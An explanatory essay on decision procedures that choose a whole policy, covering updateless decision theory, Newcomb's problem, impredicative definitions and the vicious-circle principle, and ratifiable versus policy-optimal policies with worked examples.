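# Decision procedures that choose a policy by comparing all policies, including their own

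## What is it to choose one policy from among all policies?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow from its choice. Most textbook rules compare acts, such as taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. Some theories instead compare policies, which are rules that assign an act to every observation the agent might make, for instance "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, and otherwise leave it". On such a theory, the agent should find the best of all policies and then do what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. The best policy is itself one of the policies compared, and in some versions the method of comparing is compared too. Some logicians have distrusted definitions with this kind of loop. Whether their distrust is fair here depends on exactly where the loop lies, and seeing that requires a few definitions.

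### Acts, observations and policies

In a decision problem, an agent chooses among several acts, and the outcome depends on both the act and the state of the world. The expected value of an act (often called "expected utility") is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the corresponding state will obtain if the agent performs the act. The weights must assume that the agent performs the act because the act can affect how probable each state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. If a pass is worth 100, a fail is worth 0, the effort of studying is worth −10, and studying raises the chance of a pass from 0.5 to 0.9, then studying has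 an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 50 for not studying.

An observation is whatever the agent learns before it acts, and a policy π assigns an act π(o) to each possible observation o. With n acts and m possible observations there are nᵐ policies, since each observation can go with any of the acts. Two acts give 4 policies with two possible observations and 1,024 with ten. Let Π be the set of all policies, and let V(π) be the expected value of following π, calculated from the probabilities the agent has before it observes anything. A best policy is a π* in Π such that V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every π in Π. An agent that chooses this way works out π*, then observes o and performs π*(o). Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this policy selection. It is the core of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on the discussion site LessWrong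 in 2009. The theory is called updateless because the agent does not update on its observation before it picks a policy.

An agent usually does just as well by waiting for the observation and then picking the best act. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where it does not. A trading program has grown rich, and a researcher who has its source code can predict what it will do. The researcher also has a virus that, once deployed, will cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will deploy it only if quite sure the program will pay. A program that chooses after seeing the virus will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. If the program's policy is to refuse, the researcher does not deploy the virus, and the program loses nothing.

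In general, policy selection cannot do worse by the measure V than choosing separately at each observation, because choosing separately also produces a policy in Π, and V(π*) is at least as high as the value of any policy in Π. But V evaluates policies from the standpoint of an agent that has not yet observed anything. The inequality doesn't show why an agent already looking at the virus should still be bound by that standpoint.

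### Policy, procedure and definition

"The smallest prime factor of 91" is a definition, and the number that fits it is 7. Trial division, which tries 2, 3, 5 and then 7, is one procedure for finding that number, and looking it up in a table is another.

The same distinctions apply to choice. "The policy with the highest expected value" is a definition, and π* is the policy that fits it. A decision procedure takes a description of a decision problem and returns an act or a policy, for instance by listing every policy and calculating V for each. In economics, Oliva and Zahn (2018) make a similar distinction in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures* between a choice function, which records only what an agent picks from each set of alternatives, and a choice procedure, which describes the steps the agent takes to reach that choice. Two people shopping online may buy the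 same hard drive even though one inspected every page of results and the other sorted the list by price and took the top item.

A fault in one of these things need not be a fault in the others. A program that never halts is a bad procedure, and a phrase that fits nothing, or too many things, is a bad definition. Soares and Fallenstein rely on this distinction when they present a version of updateless decision theory that no computer could run, because it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. They justify using the oracle by saying that they are defining what it means to choose the best policy, not offering a practical algorithm.

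One might also object that an agent doesn't choose a policy, but has one and chooses acts in accordance with it. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each joining a problem to an act, so an agent that is free to choose each act is in effect choosing the policy. (Barnett's policies assign acts to whole decision problems, not to observations within one problem, but the reply applies to both.) He seems right that an agent can choose a policy entry by entry, but it does not follow that the result will be the policy that a comparison of whole policies would have picked.

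### Two copies and ten dollars

Wei Dai found an example of the difference in 2010, as a counterexample to the first version of updateless decision theory. Someone copies an agent, tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies run the same program, want the same thing and cannot talk to each other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. With two observations and two acts, there are four policies.

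| Policy | Act on "1" | Act on "2" | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | A | A | $0 |
| π₂ | B | B | $0 |
| π₃ | A | B | $10 |
| π₄ | B | A | $10 |

The first case is an agent that considers only the number it has received and asks what each of its two options would imply about the other copy's choice. If it concludes that the other copy will match it, both options lead to $0. It has to break the tie somehow, say by picking A, and the other copy picks A too because it runs the same program. If it concludes instead that the other copy will do the opposite, both options lead to $10, so both copies again break the tie by picking A and get nothing, though each expected $10. Treating the other copy's choice as a coin toss also produces a tie, because both options then have an expected payoff of $5.

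An agent that compares whole policies finds the values in the last column of the table. It also faces a tie, between π₃ and π₄, but this one is harmless because both copies break it the same way. If they choose π₃, copy 1 performs π₃(1) = A and copy 2 performs π₃(2) = B. They can coordinate because they run the same program, which made them fail when they chose separately.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two methods as formulas. With small changes of notation they are:

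EUₒ(a) = Σ M(o, a, E) · U(E)

EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) · U(E)

The sums run over the possible histories E of the world, and U(E) is the value of a history. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition". In the upper formula it gives the probability of E if the program returns act a on observation o, and in the lower one the probability of E if the program implements the whole policy π. An agent using the upper formula has to wait for o, while one using the lower formula can finish the calculation before any observation arrives and then only look up the entry it needs.

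Separate choice can succeed with a suitable M, since the values in the upper formula depend on M. Suppose that, according to the agent's M, copy 2 picks B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 1 picks A whatever copy 2 does. Then A is worth $10 and B nothing on "1", the reverse holds on "2", and the copies collect their money. A tie-break that favours A on "1" and B on "2" would also work. But whoever wrote that M or tie-break had in effect already chosen π₃, so the comparison of whole policies was made by someone other than the agent.

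LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives another example, in which the trouble arises without a tie. An experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Always taking $20 is worth $20, always taking $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so an agent that compares whole policies always takes $20. Suppose the agent instead chooses separately for each side of the coin, treating its answer on the other side as fixed and assigning probability q to that answer being $20. Asking for $20 then has an expected value of 20q dollars and asking for $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − q), so the agent prefers $20 only if q is above 1/3. If q starts lower, the agent asks for $10 on both sides, which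 confirms its belief that its other answer was probably $10.

### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two older problems serve as test cases throughout this literature. Nozick (1969) introduced Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has set out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

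| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the bottom figure is $1,000 higher, which is the argument for taking both boxes. The argument for taking one is that the prediction is reliable. If the being is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever the prediction is more than 50.05 per cent reliable. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because it counts only what an act causes, whereas evidential decision theory recommends taking one because it counts whatever the act is evidence for.

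The Prisoner's Dilemma goes back to a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues in 1950, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) recounts; Albert Tucker supplied the story. Two prisoners in separate cells each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). With Soares and Fallenstein's numbers, and the row player's payoff first:

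| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 2 each. If the players are instead exact copies of each other, certain to make the same move, then either both get 2 or both get 1, and many people feel that this changes what a player should do. David Lewis, Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed that a dilemma between such twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them, because the twin's move plays the role of the prediction.

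In both problems, the agent observes nothing relevant before it acts, so there are just two policies, one for each act, and comparing policies instead of acts makes no difference by itself. The dispute is over whether the prediction, or the twin's move, should vary with the option being evaluated. Updateless decision theory and its later relative, functional decision theory, let it vary.

### Well-founded definitions and fixed points

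The factorial is defined in terms of itself: 0! = 1, and n! = n × (n − 1)! for every larger n. This self-reference is harmless because 3! depends on 2!, which depends on 1!, which depends on 0!, whose value the definition gives directly. A definition or a recursion is well-founded when every such chain of dependence ends after finitely many steps. The equation n! = (n + 1)! ÷ (n + 1) is also true of factorials, but it is not well-founded as a definition, because 3! would depend on 4!, 4! on 5!, and so on without ever reaching a known value.

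A fixed point of a rule is an object that the rule maps to itself. The rule "halve it and add 3" maps 10 to 8 and 8 to 7, but it maps 6 to 6, so 6 is a fixed point. "Add 1" has no fixed point, and "square it" has two, 0 and 1. Suppose we define x as the number equal to x/2 + 3. This definition is not well-founded, since x depends on x, but exactly one number satisfies it. Other definitions that are not well-founded can fit nothing, like x = x + 1, or several things, like x = x².

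A choice is a fixed point if the rule still recommends it once we assume that the agent will make it. In the coin game, if we assume that the agent asks for $10 on the other side, its best answer on this side is $10, and if we assume $20, its best answer is $20. Both are fixed points, though one pays twice as much. In the case of the two copies, suppose that each copy makes its best reply to the act that a given policy assigns to the other. Then π₃ leads back to π₃ and π₄ to π₄, so both are fixed points, while π₁ and π₂ lead to each other, so neither is.

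### Where the chooser re-enters

In ordinary optimisation, a function maps options to scores, and the person choosing is outside that function. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of someone playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to what appears on the screen. An agent that is part of the world it is evaluating has no such function available, because its own action is one of the facts about that world. The definition of its choice can then refer to the agent itself in four places: the set of policies it compares, the values it assigns, the inputs its policies take, and the choice of a procedure.

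The chosen policy is one of the policies being compared. For example, the agent with two copies defines its choice as the best of π₁, π₂, π₃ and π₄, and the answer, π₃, is on that list. The vicious-circle principle of Bertrand Russell and Henri Poincaré forbids defining an object in terms of a totality that contains it.

The value of a policy can depend on which policy the agent has, or on which one others expect it to have. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only one and $1,000 if it expected the agent to take both, so the policy has no single value until the prediction is fixed.

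The observation a policy takes as input can include a policy. Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma read each other's programs before they move, and each program is "cooperate if and only if the other program cooperates with me". One cannot work out what either program will do without already knowing what the other will do. Mutual cooperation is consistent with both programs, and so is mutual defection.

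An agent can decide which decision procedure to use, as Soares and Fallenstein remark, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms. They imagine an agent that follows causal decision theory, can rewrite its own program, and is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a fresh copy of itself. If it leaves its program alone, both it and the copy will defect and it will get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2. The agent therefore concludes, using causal decision theory, that it should stop using that procedure.

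## Is it circular to pick a policy out of a set that contains it?

Logicians call a definition impredicative if it picks out an object by generalising over a collection that contains it. "The best of all policies" is an impredicative definition. Early in the twentieth century, Henri Poincaré and Bertrand Russell blamed such definitions for a series of contradictions in the foundations of mathematics.

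### The paradoxes behind the ban

Most classes are not members of themselves. The class of all cats, for example, is not a cat. Let R be the class of all classes that do not belong to themselves. If R belongs to itself, then by definition it does not. If R does not belong to itself, then by definition it does. In a June 1902 letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic*, Russell concluded that "under certain circumstances a definable collection does not form a totality".

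Berry's paradox starts from the fact that there are only finitely many strings of fewer than 200 English characters, so they can name only finitely many numbers. Some whole numbers therefore have no name that short, and one of these must be the smallest. But the phrase "the least integer not nameable in less than 200 characters" names that number in 58 characters.

Poincaré and Russell thought that both definitions are circular, although neither mentions itself openly, as Øystein Linnebo explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Predicative and Impredicative Definitions*. To work out what belongs to R, we have to examine all classes, including R itself, and Berry's phrase is one of the names that it generalises over. Alfred North Whitehead and Russell turned this diagnosis into a rule, the vicious-circle principle, in *The Theory of Logical Types*, a chapter of their *Principia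 Mathematica*: "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection."

They also put it another way. A collection has no total if having one would give it members that we could define only in terms of that total. By "no total" they meant that nobody can say anything meaningful about all the collection's members. Their example is the statement that all propositions are either true or false. It looks like a new proposition, yet it can mean something only if the collection of propositions is already complete. To solve this, they sorted propositions into levels. A statement about all the propositions on one level belongs to the next level up, so it is never one of the propositions it is about.

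### Gödel's three versions

Gödel (1944), in *Russell's mathematical logic*, pointed out that Russell's wording covers three different principles:

- No totality can contain members definable only in terms of that totality.
- No totality can contain members that involve that totality.
- No totality can contain members that presuppose that totality.

Gödel found the versions with "involve" and "presuppose" much more plausible than the one with "definable". But only the "definable" version rules out impredicative definitions, and with them a good deal of ordinary mathematics. For example, the least upper bound of a set of numbers is defined as the smallest of the set's upper bounds, so its definition refers to a collection that includes it. The standard proof that every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound relies on such a definition. Gödel took the conflict as evidence against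 the principle rather than against mathematics.

The policy π₃, which the agent chose in the game with two copies, seems to satisfy all three. It tells copy 1 to pick A and copy 2 to pick B. That description mentions no other policy, so π₃ is not definable *only* in terms of the whole set. (Linnebo states this version without "only", as a ban on defining anything in terms of a totality that contains it. "The best of all policies" does break that stricter rule.) π₃ also does not involve the set of policies, since it consists of two entries, each pairing a number with a letter. It would be the same pair of entries if nobody had ever thought of the other three policies, so it does not presuppose them.

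Unlike a policy, an instruction can involve the set that contains it. Suppose someone adds a fifth line to the list, "do whatever the best entry on this list prescribes". The first four lines have payoffs of their own, but the fifth has none until we know which entry is best. If π₃ is best, the fifth line amounts to π₃ and also earns $10. If the fifth line is itself the best, it prescribes only whatever it prescribes, and the copies have no act to perform. This is a real circle, and the "involve" version of the principle would keep the fifth line off the list. (Haim Gaifman later proposed a counterpart for decisions, which bars reasons that refer in an essential way to the choosing itself.) But a policy, in the sense used here, is an assignment of acts to observations, and there are only four of those, so the fifth line either describes one of the four in other words or doesn't describe a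 policy at all.

### The objection, premise by premise

Poincaré and Russell's reasoning applies to policies as follows:

1. Anyone who generalises over a totality presupposes every member of it.
2. "The best of all policies" generalises over the set of all policies.
3. The policy that fits this phrase is a member of that set.
4. So the definition presupposes the policy it is meant to define.
5. No legitimate definition presupposes the thing it defines.
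6. So "the best of all policies" is not a legitimate definition.

The chosen policy belongs to the set, because an agent can choose only a policy that is available to it. Comparing that policy with itself does not affect the result. The definition requires V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every π in Π. When π is π*, this becomes V(π*) ≥ V(π*), which is true of any policy. If we compared each policy only with the others, the same policies would be the best.

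Russell's class R, by contrast, is defined so that a class x belongs to R if and only if x does not belong to x. Substituting R for x gives the contradiction that R belongs to R if and only if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* explains that this step does not depend on anything peculiar to classes. The same reasoning applies to a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If the barber lives in the village, he shaves himself if and only if he does not, and the natural conclusion is that there is no such barber. Applying the definition of π* to π* itself produces a triviality rather than a contradiction, at least while V gives each policy one fixed value.

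Linnebo has an example that shows much the same thing about Berry's paradox. "The least natural number that is not the sum of at most four cubes" has the same form as Berry's phrase, and it generalises over all natural numbers, including the one it picks out. It picks out 5 without paradox, since 1, 2, 3 and 4 are sums of at most four ones, but 5 would take five ones, and the next cube is 8. The trouble in Berry's case seems to come from "nameable", which makes the phrase depend on what phrases like it can name. Gödel also observed that logicians can avoid the paradoxes without the vicious-circle principle by using the simple theory of types, which separates individuals from properties of individuals, and those from properties of properties, and treats sentences that mix the types wrongly as meaningless.

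The claim that generalising presupposes every member is less clear than it looks. Whitehead and Russell themselves accepted that we can understand a generalisation without knowing each of its instances. They required only that it be settled, for any given object, whether the generalisation covers it. The set of policies easily meets this requirement, since we can check whether any given table lists exactly one of the available acts next to each observation.

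Gödel went further and denied that "all" has to be shorthand for a long conjunction, "this one and this one and this one". He mentioned a suggestion by C. H. Langford and Rudolf Carnap that a general statement might mean that something is necessary or provable. He thought this reading had difficulties, but it works well in the game with two copies, where we can prove a claim about all four policies by examining only one. The rules never pay a copy more than $10, and π₃ pays $10, so no policy is better than π₃.

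The remaining premise is that no definition may presuppose what it defines. Frank Ramsey replied in 1925 that we can identify a man as the tallest in a group that includes him without any vicious circle. The man exists and has his height whether or not anyone compares him with the others. Gödel made the general point by separating two senses of "presuppose". We may need to measure everyone else to *know* that this man is the tallest, but his *existence* does not depend on them. If objects exist independently of our constructions, Gödel saw nothing absurd in our being able to describe some of them only by referring to a totality that includes them. In the same way, an agent may need to work out what π₁, π₂ and π₄ pay before it knows that π₃ is a best policy, but π₃ pays $10 regardless.

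It is a little odd that Russell needed to hear this, because according to *Definitions and Contradictions*, he held that a definition cannot bring a new object into being. Ramsey, Gödel and W. V. Quine complained that his ban on impredicative definitions did not fit his realism about the things he was generalising over. Jung (1999) defends Russell against this complaint in *Russell, Presupposition, and the Vicious-Circle Principle*. If Jung is right, Russell's position was consistent, but we would still need a further argument to show that his ban applies to something as simple as a table of acts.

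Gödel's reply might seem to make the legitimacy of policy selection depend on whether unused policies really exist, and a policy that nobody has ever followed does seem more like a character in a story than like a man in a room. But we can use such definitions for fictional characters too. In Linnebo's example, we define Julia as the most beautiful character in the story of Cinderella and conclude that Julia is Cinderella, without believing that Cinderella exists. Linnebo suggests that Ramsey, and later Paul Bernays, had a better explanation of why such definitions are harmless. On their view, they are harmless because we can specify the object in some other way. Bernays pointed out that a set with n elements has 2ⁿ subsets, because each element can be in or out independently of the rest, and that we know this without defining the subsets one at a time. We can generate policies in the same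 way, by choosing an act for each observation. This seems to me the better defence for policies, since it requires only that someone could write π₃ down.

### Replacing "all" with a list

With finitely many policies, we can do without the generalisation altogether. In the game with two copies, "V(π*) ≥ V(π) for every π in Π" is equivalent to

V(π*) ≥ V(π₁) and V(π*) ≥ V(π₂) and V(π*) ≥ V(π₃) and V(π*) ≥ V(π₄).

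Each name on the right stands for a table we have already written out, so we can replace each name with its payoff. A best policy is then one that pays at least $0, at least $0, at least $10 and at least $10. This condition no longer contains the word "all", and both π₃ and π₄ meet it.

To find the best policy, the agent compares π₁ with π₂, keeps the better one, compares that with π₃, and so on to the end of the list. With N policies this takes N − 1 comparisons, so the 1,024 policies for two acts and ten observations need 1,023. The agent never needs to know in advance how the search will end. The calculation is well-founded, and it picks out the same policy as the impredicative definition, or one of the tied policies if there are several. Even someone who accepted the strictest version of the vicious-circle principle could use this procedure.

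The list of policies may be far too long for anyone to go through. With two acts and 300 observations there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ policies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That would be a serious problem for the procedure, but it would not make the definition circular.

### Options that do not exist yet

Gödel granted that the circle is vicious when we construct the objects we are defining, because we cannot build a thing out of a collection that already includes it. Poincaré thought this was the normal case in mathematics, where a legitimate definition constructs its object. The economist G. L. S. Shackle held a similar view of choice. He thought people invent their options as they deliberate, by imagining what they might do and what might follow, rather than finding them ready-made.

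Suppose a committee is choosing a design for a bridge, and someone proposes combining the best features of every design under consideration. The proposal is itself a new design, so the same proposal can be made again about the larger collection. If this can go on indefinitely, "all the designs" looks very much like a collection with no total in Whitehead and Russell's sense, because every attempt to total it yields a new member defined in terms of the total. The committee can choose only the best design so far, because "the best of all designs" does not yet refer to anything.

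I think this is a good objection to treating an agent's *acts* as given, but it has much less force against policies once the acts and observations are fixed. With two acts and two observations, there are exactly four policies, so the agent can't discover another by deliberating. If it discovers a third act, there are nine policies, and it can run the comparison again.

Infinitely many observations create a different difficulty. Suppose an agent must choose A or B every day forever. A policy is then an endless sequence of As and Bs, which nobody can write out as a table. There are more such sequences than finite descriptions, so most have no description at all. Bernays was content to reason about infinite sets by analogy with finite ones, as if someone had made infinitely many independent choices. Predicativists, who accept only predicative definitions, object to this reasoning. According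 to Weaver's *Predicativity Beyond Γ0*, their central principle is that sets have to be "built up from below".

They would object, for example, to defining a policy by the following tie-breaking rule. Suppose several policies tie for best. On day 1, the rule chooses A if any best policy starts with A, and B otherwise. On each later day, it chooses A if any best policy starts with the acts already chosen and continues with A, and B otherwise. Each choice depends on the set of all policies, including the one the rule is producing. If that policy exists independently of the rule, the rule is just a complicated way of describing it. But if the policy comes into existence only as the rule makes its choices, the rule depends on a collection that does not exist yet.

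The difficulty also depends on how we count policies. Gödel reported Leon Chwistek's result that unrestricted impredicative definitions lead to a contradiction if we also assume that different definitions always define different notions. So the defence of policy selection relies on treating two descriptions of the same assignment of acts as one policy. Someone who thinks of a policy as a piece of text has more reason to worry.

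A constructivist can still handle some infinite problems. If each day's payoff depends only on that day's act, the best policy is to take the better act each day, and this definition generalises over two acts at a time instead of over all policies. Predicative methods are also stronger than they first appeared. Weaver notes that they are enough for most of core mathematics, and Linnebo adds that this includes most of what the empirical sciences need. The objection still applies when an act's value depends on the acts taken on infinitely many other days and nobody has found a way to specify the best policy without referring to all policies.

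### When no policy is best, or no program can follow the best one

An infinite set of policies can also lack a best member, which is a problem unrelated to circularity. Suppose the agent names a whole number n, starting from 1, and receives 1 − 1/n dollars, so naming 100 pays 99 cents. No policy is best, because naming n + 1 always pays more than naming n. The payoffs approach their least upper bound of $1 but never reach it.

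No policy in this game fits the description "the best of all policies", just as no number satisfies x = x + 1. Banning impredicative definitions would not help, because every policy in the game has a predicative definition and there would still be no best one. The usual remedy is to settle for a policy that is close enough. An agent that accepts anything within a cent of the least upper bound can name 100 or any larger number. The description "a policy within a cent of the least upper bound for all policies" works even though it is still impredicative, since it generalises over the policies that fit it.

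In other cases there is a best policy, but no computer program can carry it out. Imagine a numbered list of all computer programs. Someone draws one at random, with probability 1/2ⁿ for program n, and shows it to the agent. The agent can pass, which pays $1, or bet, which pays $2 when the program halts and nothing if it runs forever. A computer can administer this game by running the program and paying out if it halts. The best policy is to bet on exactly those programs that halt. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, so no program can follow this policy.

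If we compare only the policies that some program can follow, the best policy lies outside the class, and the class has no best member. Every policy in it makes a mistake about at least one program, say program n. Correcting that mistake gives another policy that a program can follow, worth 1/2ⁿ dollars more. Marcus Hutter used a weighted mixture of all computable environments to define an ideal agent called AIXI, and the best policy against that mixture is also uncomputable.

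The best policy in the betting game does not need an impredicative definition. We can define it as "bet on program n if there is a number k such that program n halts within k steps". This definition generalises over numbers and does not mention policies. A predicativist who takes the natural numbers for granted, as Weaver does, can accept it, even though no machine could implement the policy.

### Searching programs up to a fixed length

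An agent can avoid both the generalisation over infinitely many policies and the missing maximum by limiting its search. Suppose it considers only programs of at most L bits. Counting the empty program, there are 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 of these, or 2,097,151 if L is 20. It allows each program at most T steps on each observation, and substitutes a default act if the program has not answered by then. Each program then determines a policy, and since there are finitely many policies, at least one of them is best.

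The limit on length would not by itself keep the search from running forever. "Find the best program of at most L digits and run it" is itself a program, and when L is large it will usually have fewer than L digits, because writing L takes few digits (one million takes only 20 in binary). So the searching program is on the list it searches. Without a time limit, it would have to run itself to find out how well it does, and that run would start another search, which would reach the same entry and start another, and so on.

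The time limit prevents this. The searching program allows each program on the list T steps, which is too few to try out the whole list. When it reaches its own entry, the trial therefore runs out of time, and the search records the default act and moves on. With L = 20, ten observations and T = 1,000, trying out every program on every observation takes at most about 21 billion steps, a large but finite number. This resembles Whitehead and Russell's levels, in that the full search takes longer than it allows any program on the list to take. The policy that the search finally carries out is still on the list, because it is the winning program's policy.

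Programmers often deliberately let a program range over programs that include itself. *In Praise of Impredicativity* (Bry, 2019) gives the example of Prolog, where programmers can apply an optimisation to the code that specifies it. This is useful as long as the process stops.

Whether limiting the search leaves the agent with a worse policy depends on the problem. If there are finitely many acts and observations, every policy is a finite table, so with large enough L and T the search covers every policy and finds a best one. Whitehead and Russell had hoped for something similar in logic. They adopted an axiom of reducibility, which says roughly that every impredicative definition has a predicative equivalent, and most people found it intolerably ad hoc. For finite tables, we can prove the equivalence without an axiom. In the betting game, however, whatever L and T the agent chooses, some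 longer or slower program follows a better policy than the one the search selects, so the agent has to decide where to stop looking.

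## What if the value of a policy depends on which policy is chosen?

In Newcomb's problem, a policy π has no single value V(π) until we fix the prediction. So we give V two arguments, and let V(π, σ) be the expected value of following π when everything that responds to the agent's policy responds to σ. Predictors, copies of the agent, and people who know its habits all respond to its policy.

If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, Newcomb's problem has four values:

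| Policy followed (π) | Predictor responds to "one box" | Predictor responds to "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

The bottom-left figure is the expected payoff for an agent that takes both boxes after the predictor has examined a policy of taking one. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99, so the agent expects 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000 dollars.

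A policy σ is ratifiable if V(σ, σ) ≥ V(π, σ) for every π in Π. In the table, σ then has the highest value in its own column, so an agent that has settled on σ and knows that the predictor responded to σ gains nothing by switching. Taking both boxes is ratifiable, because $11,000 is more than $10,000. Taking one box is not, because the agent could switch and get another $1,000.

A policy π is policy-optimal if V(π, π) ≥ V(ρ, ρ) for every ρ in Π. This rule compares only the cells on the diagonal, where the agent follows the same policy that the predictor responded to. Taking one box is policy-optimal because it is worth $990,000, while taking both is worth $11,000.

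The definition of a ratifiable policy refers to its own result. To find the best policy we need to know which column to look in, and the column depends on which policy we pick. A ratifiable policy is therefore a fixed point of the rule that takes σ to the best policy in σ's column. The definition is clear enough, since we can test any given σ by going down its column, but there may be one ratifiable policy, several or none. Policy-optimality avoids this circularity because V(π, π) is a function of π alone. If there are finitely many policies, at least one has the highest value, and the agent can find it by searching a list as before.

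### An offer with no ratifiable act

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a problem in which neither available act is ratifiable. A program can choose a₀, which yields 1/2, or a₁, which yields 1 if the program chooses a₀ on this same problem and 0 otherwise.

| Act performed | Program's choice is a₀ | Program's choice is a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
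| a₁ | 1 | 0 |

If we assume that the program chooses one of the two acts, a₀ or a₁, then the other is better. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example to argue against theories of choice that assume the agent knows every logical truth. Such an agent would know which act its own program chooses, and so what each act is worth, and would then choose the other act, so no agent can fit that description. This contradiction does not arise on the diagonal, where a₀ is worth 1/2 and a₁ is worth 0, so a₀ is policy-optimal.

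The picture changes if the program can randomise. So far a policy has assigned one act to each observation, which makes it a pure policy. A mixed policy assigns probabilities to the acts instead. Suppose that whoever pays out on a₁ discovers the program's choice by running it a second time with fresh random numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent's own run picks a₀, and q the probability that the other run does. Then

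V(p, q) = p/2 + (1 − p)q.

For a fixed q, choosing a₀ is worth 1/2 and choosing a₁ is worth q. The best p is 0 if q is above 1/2 and 1 if q is below 1/2, so in both cases the best p differs from q. At q = 1/2 the two acts are worth the same, so every p is equally good, including p = 1/2. Choosing a₀ with probability 1/2 is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and it is worth 1/2.

To find the policy-optimal choice, we set q equal to p:

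V(p, p) = p/2 + (1 − p)p = 1.5p − p².

This is highest at p = 3/4, where it equals 0.5625. The agent does better than it would by always choosing a₀, because it occasionally chooses a₁ while the other run is likely to choose a₀. But the policy isn't ratifiable. If the other run picks a₀ with probability 3/4, then a₁ is worth 0.75 and a₀ only 0.5, so an agent that took its policy as settled would want to choose a₁ every time.

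These figures assume that the second run uses its own random numbers. If both runs use the same ones, they always make the same choice, so a₁ yields nothing whenever the agent picks it. The agent's expected payoff is then p/2, so it should always choose a₀.

### When mixing guarantees a ratifiable policy

A graph can show the best p on the vertical axis for each q on the horizontal axis. For the half-payment offer, the graph runs along the top until q reaches 1/2, drops straight down because every mixture is equally good there, and continues along the bottom. Any unbroken path from the left side of a square to the right side must cross the diagonal p = q, and this one crosses it at 1/2. With only pure policies, the graph would be two isolated corners, neither on the diagonal.

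*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and acts, where the rewards and the next state can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its act. If this dependence is continuous, there is always a ratifiable policy. Mixing matters because a mixture of two policies is another policy, and a mixture of two equally good replies is an equally good reply. Continuity ensures that as σ changes gradually, the best replies cannot switch without passing through a tie.

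Without continuity, both rules can fail. Suppose a₀ still pays 1/2, but a₁ pays 1 if q, the program's probability of choosing a₀, is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The best reply is p = 0 if q is above 1/2 and p = 1 if it is not, so no policy is ratifiable. On the diagonal, where p = q, any p above 1/2 is worth 1 − p/2. This value rises towards 0.75 as p falls towards 1/2, but drops to 0.25 at p = 1/2, so no policy is optimal either.

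Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, because even someone who has the agent's source code may have to estimate its probabilities by running the program many times. A slight change in the probabilities then changes the estimates only slightly. This seems reasonable for predictors that sample. But if a predictor can foresee each random draw, the agent has only pure policies, and the guarantee no longer applies. Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor of this kind.

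The theorem also does not determine how many ratifiable policies there are. In one of their examples, the agent plays a game against an opponent who samples from the same policy. If both pick a, each gets 2; if both pick b, each gets 1; otherwise they get nothing. Always picking a (worth 2), always picking b (worth 1) and picking a with probability 1/3 (worth 2/3) are all ratifiable. Only the first is policy-optimal, and ratifiability alone is not a reason to prefer it.

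### What a learning agent settles on

The same distinction matters for agents that learn by trial and error. A value-based reinforcement learning agent estimates how much reward each act brings in each state. It revises these estimates after each reward and increasingly chooses the acts with the highest estimates, though it still occasionally tries others. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. They assume that the agent's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it converges to, and that in the limit it chooses only acts with the highest estimates.

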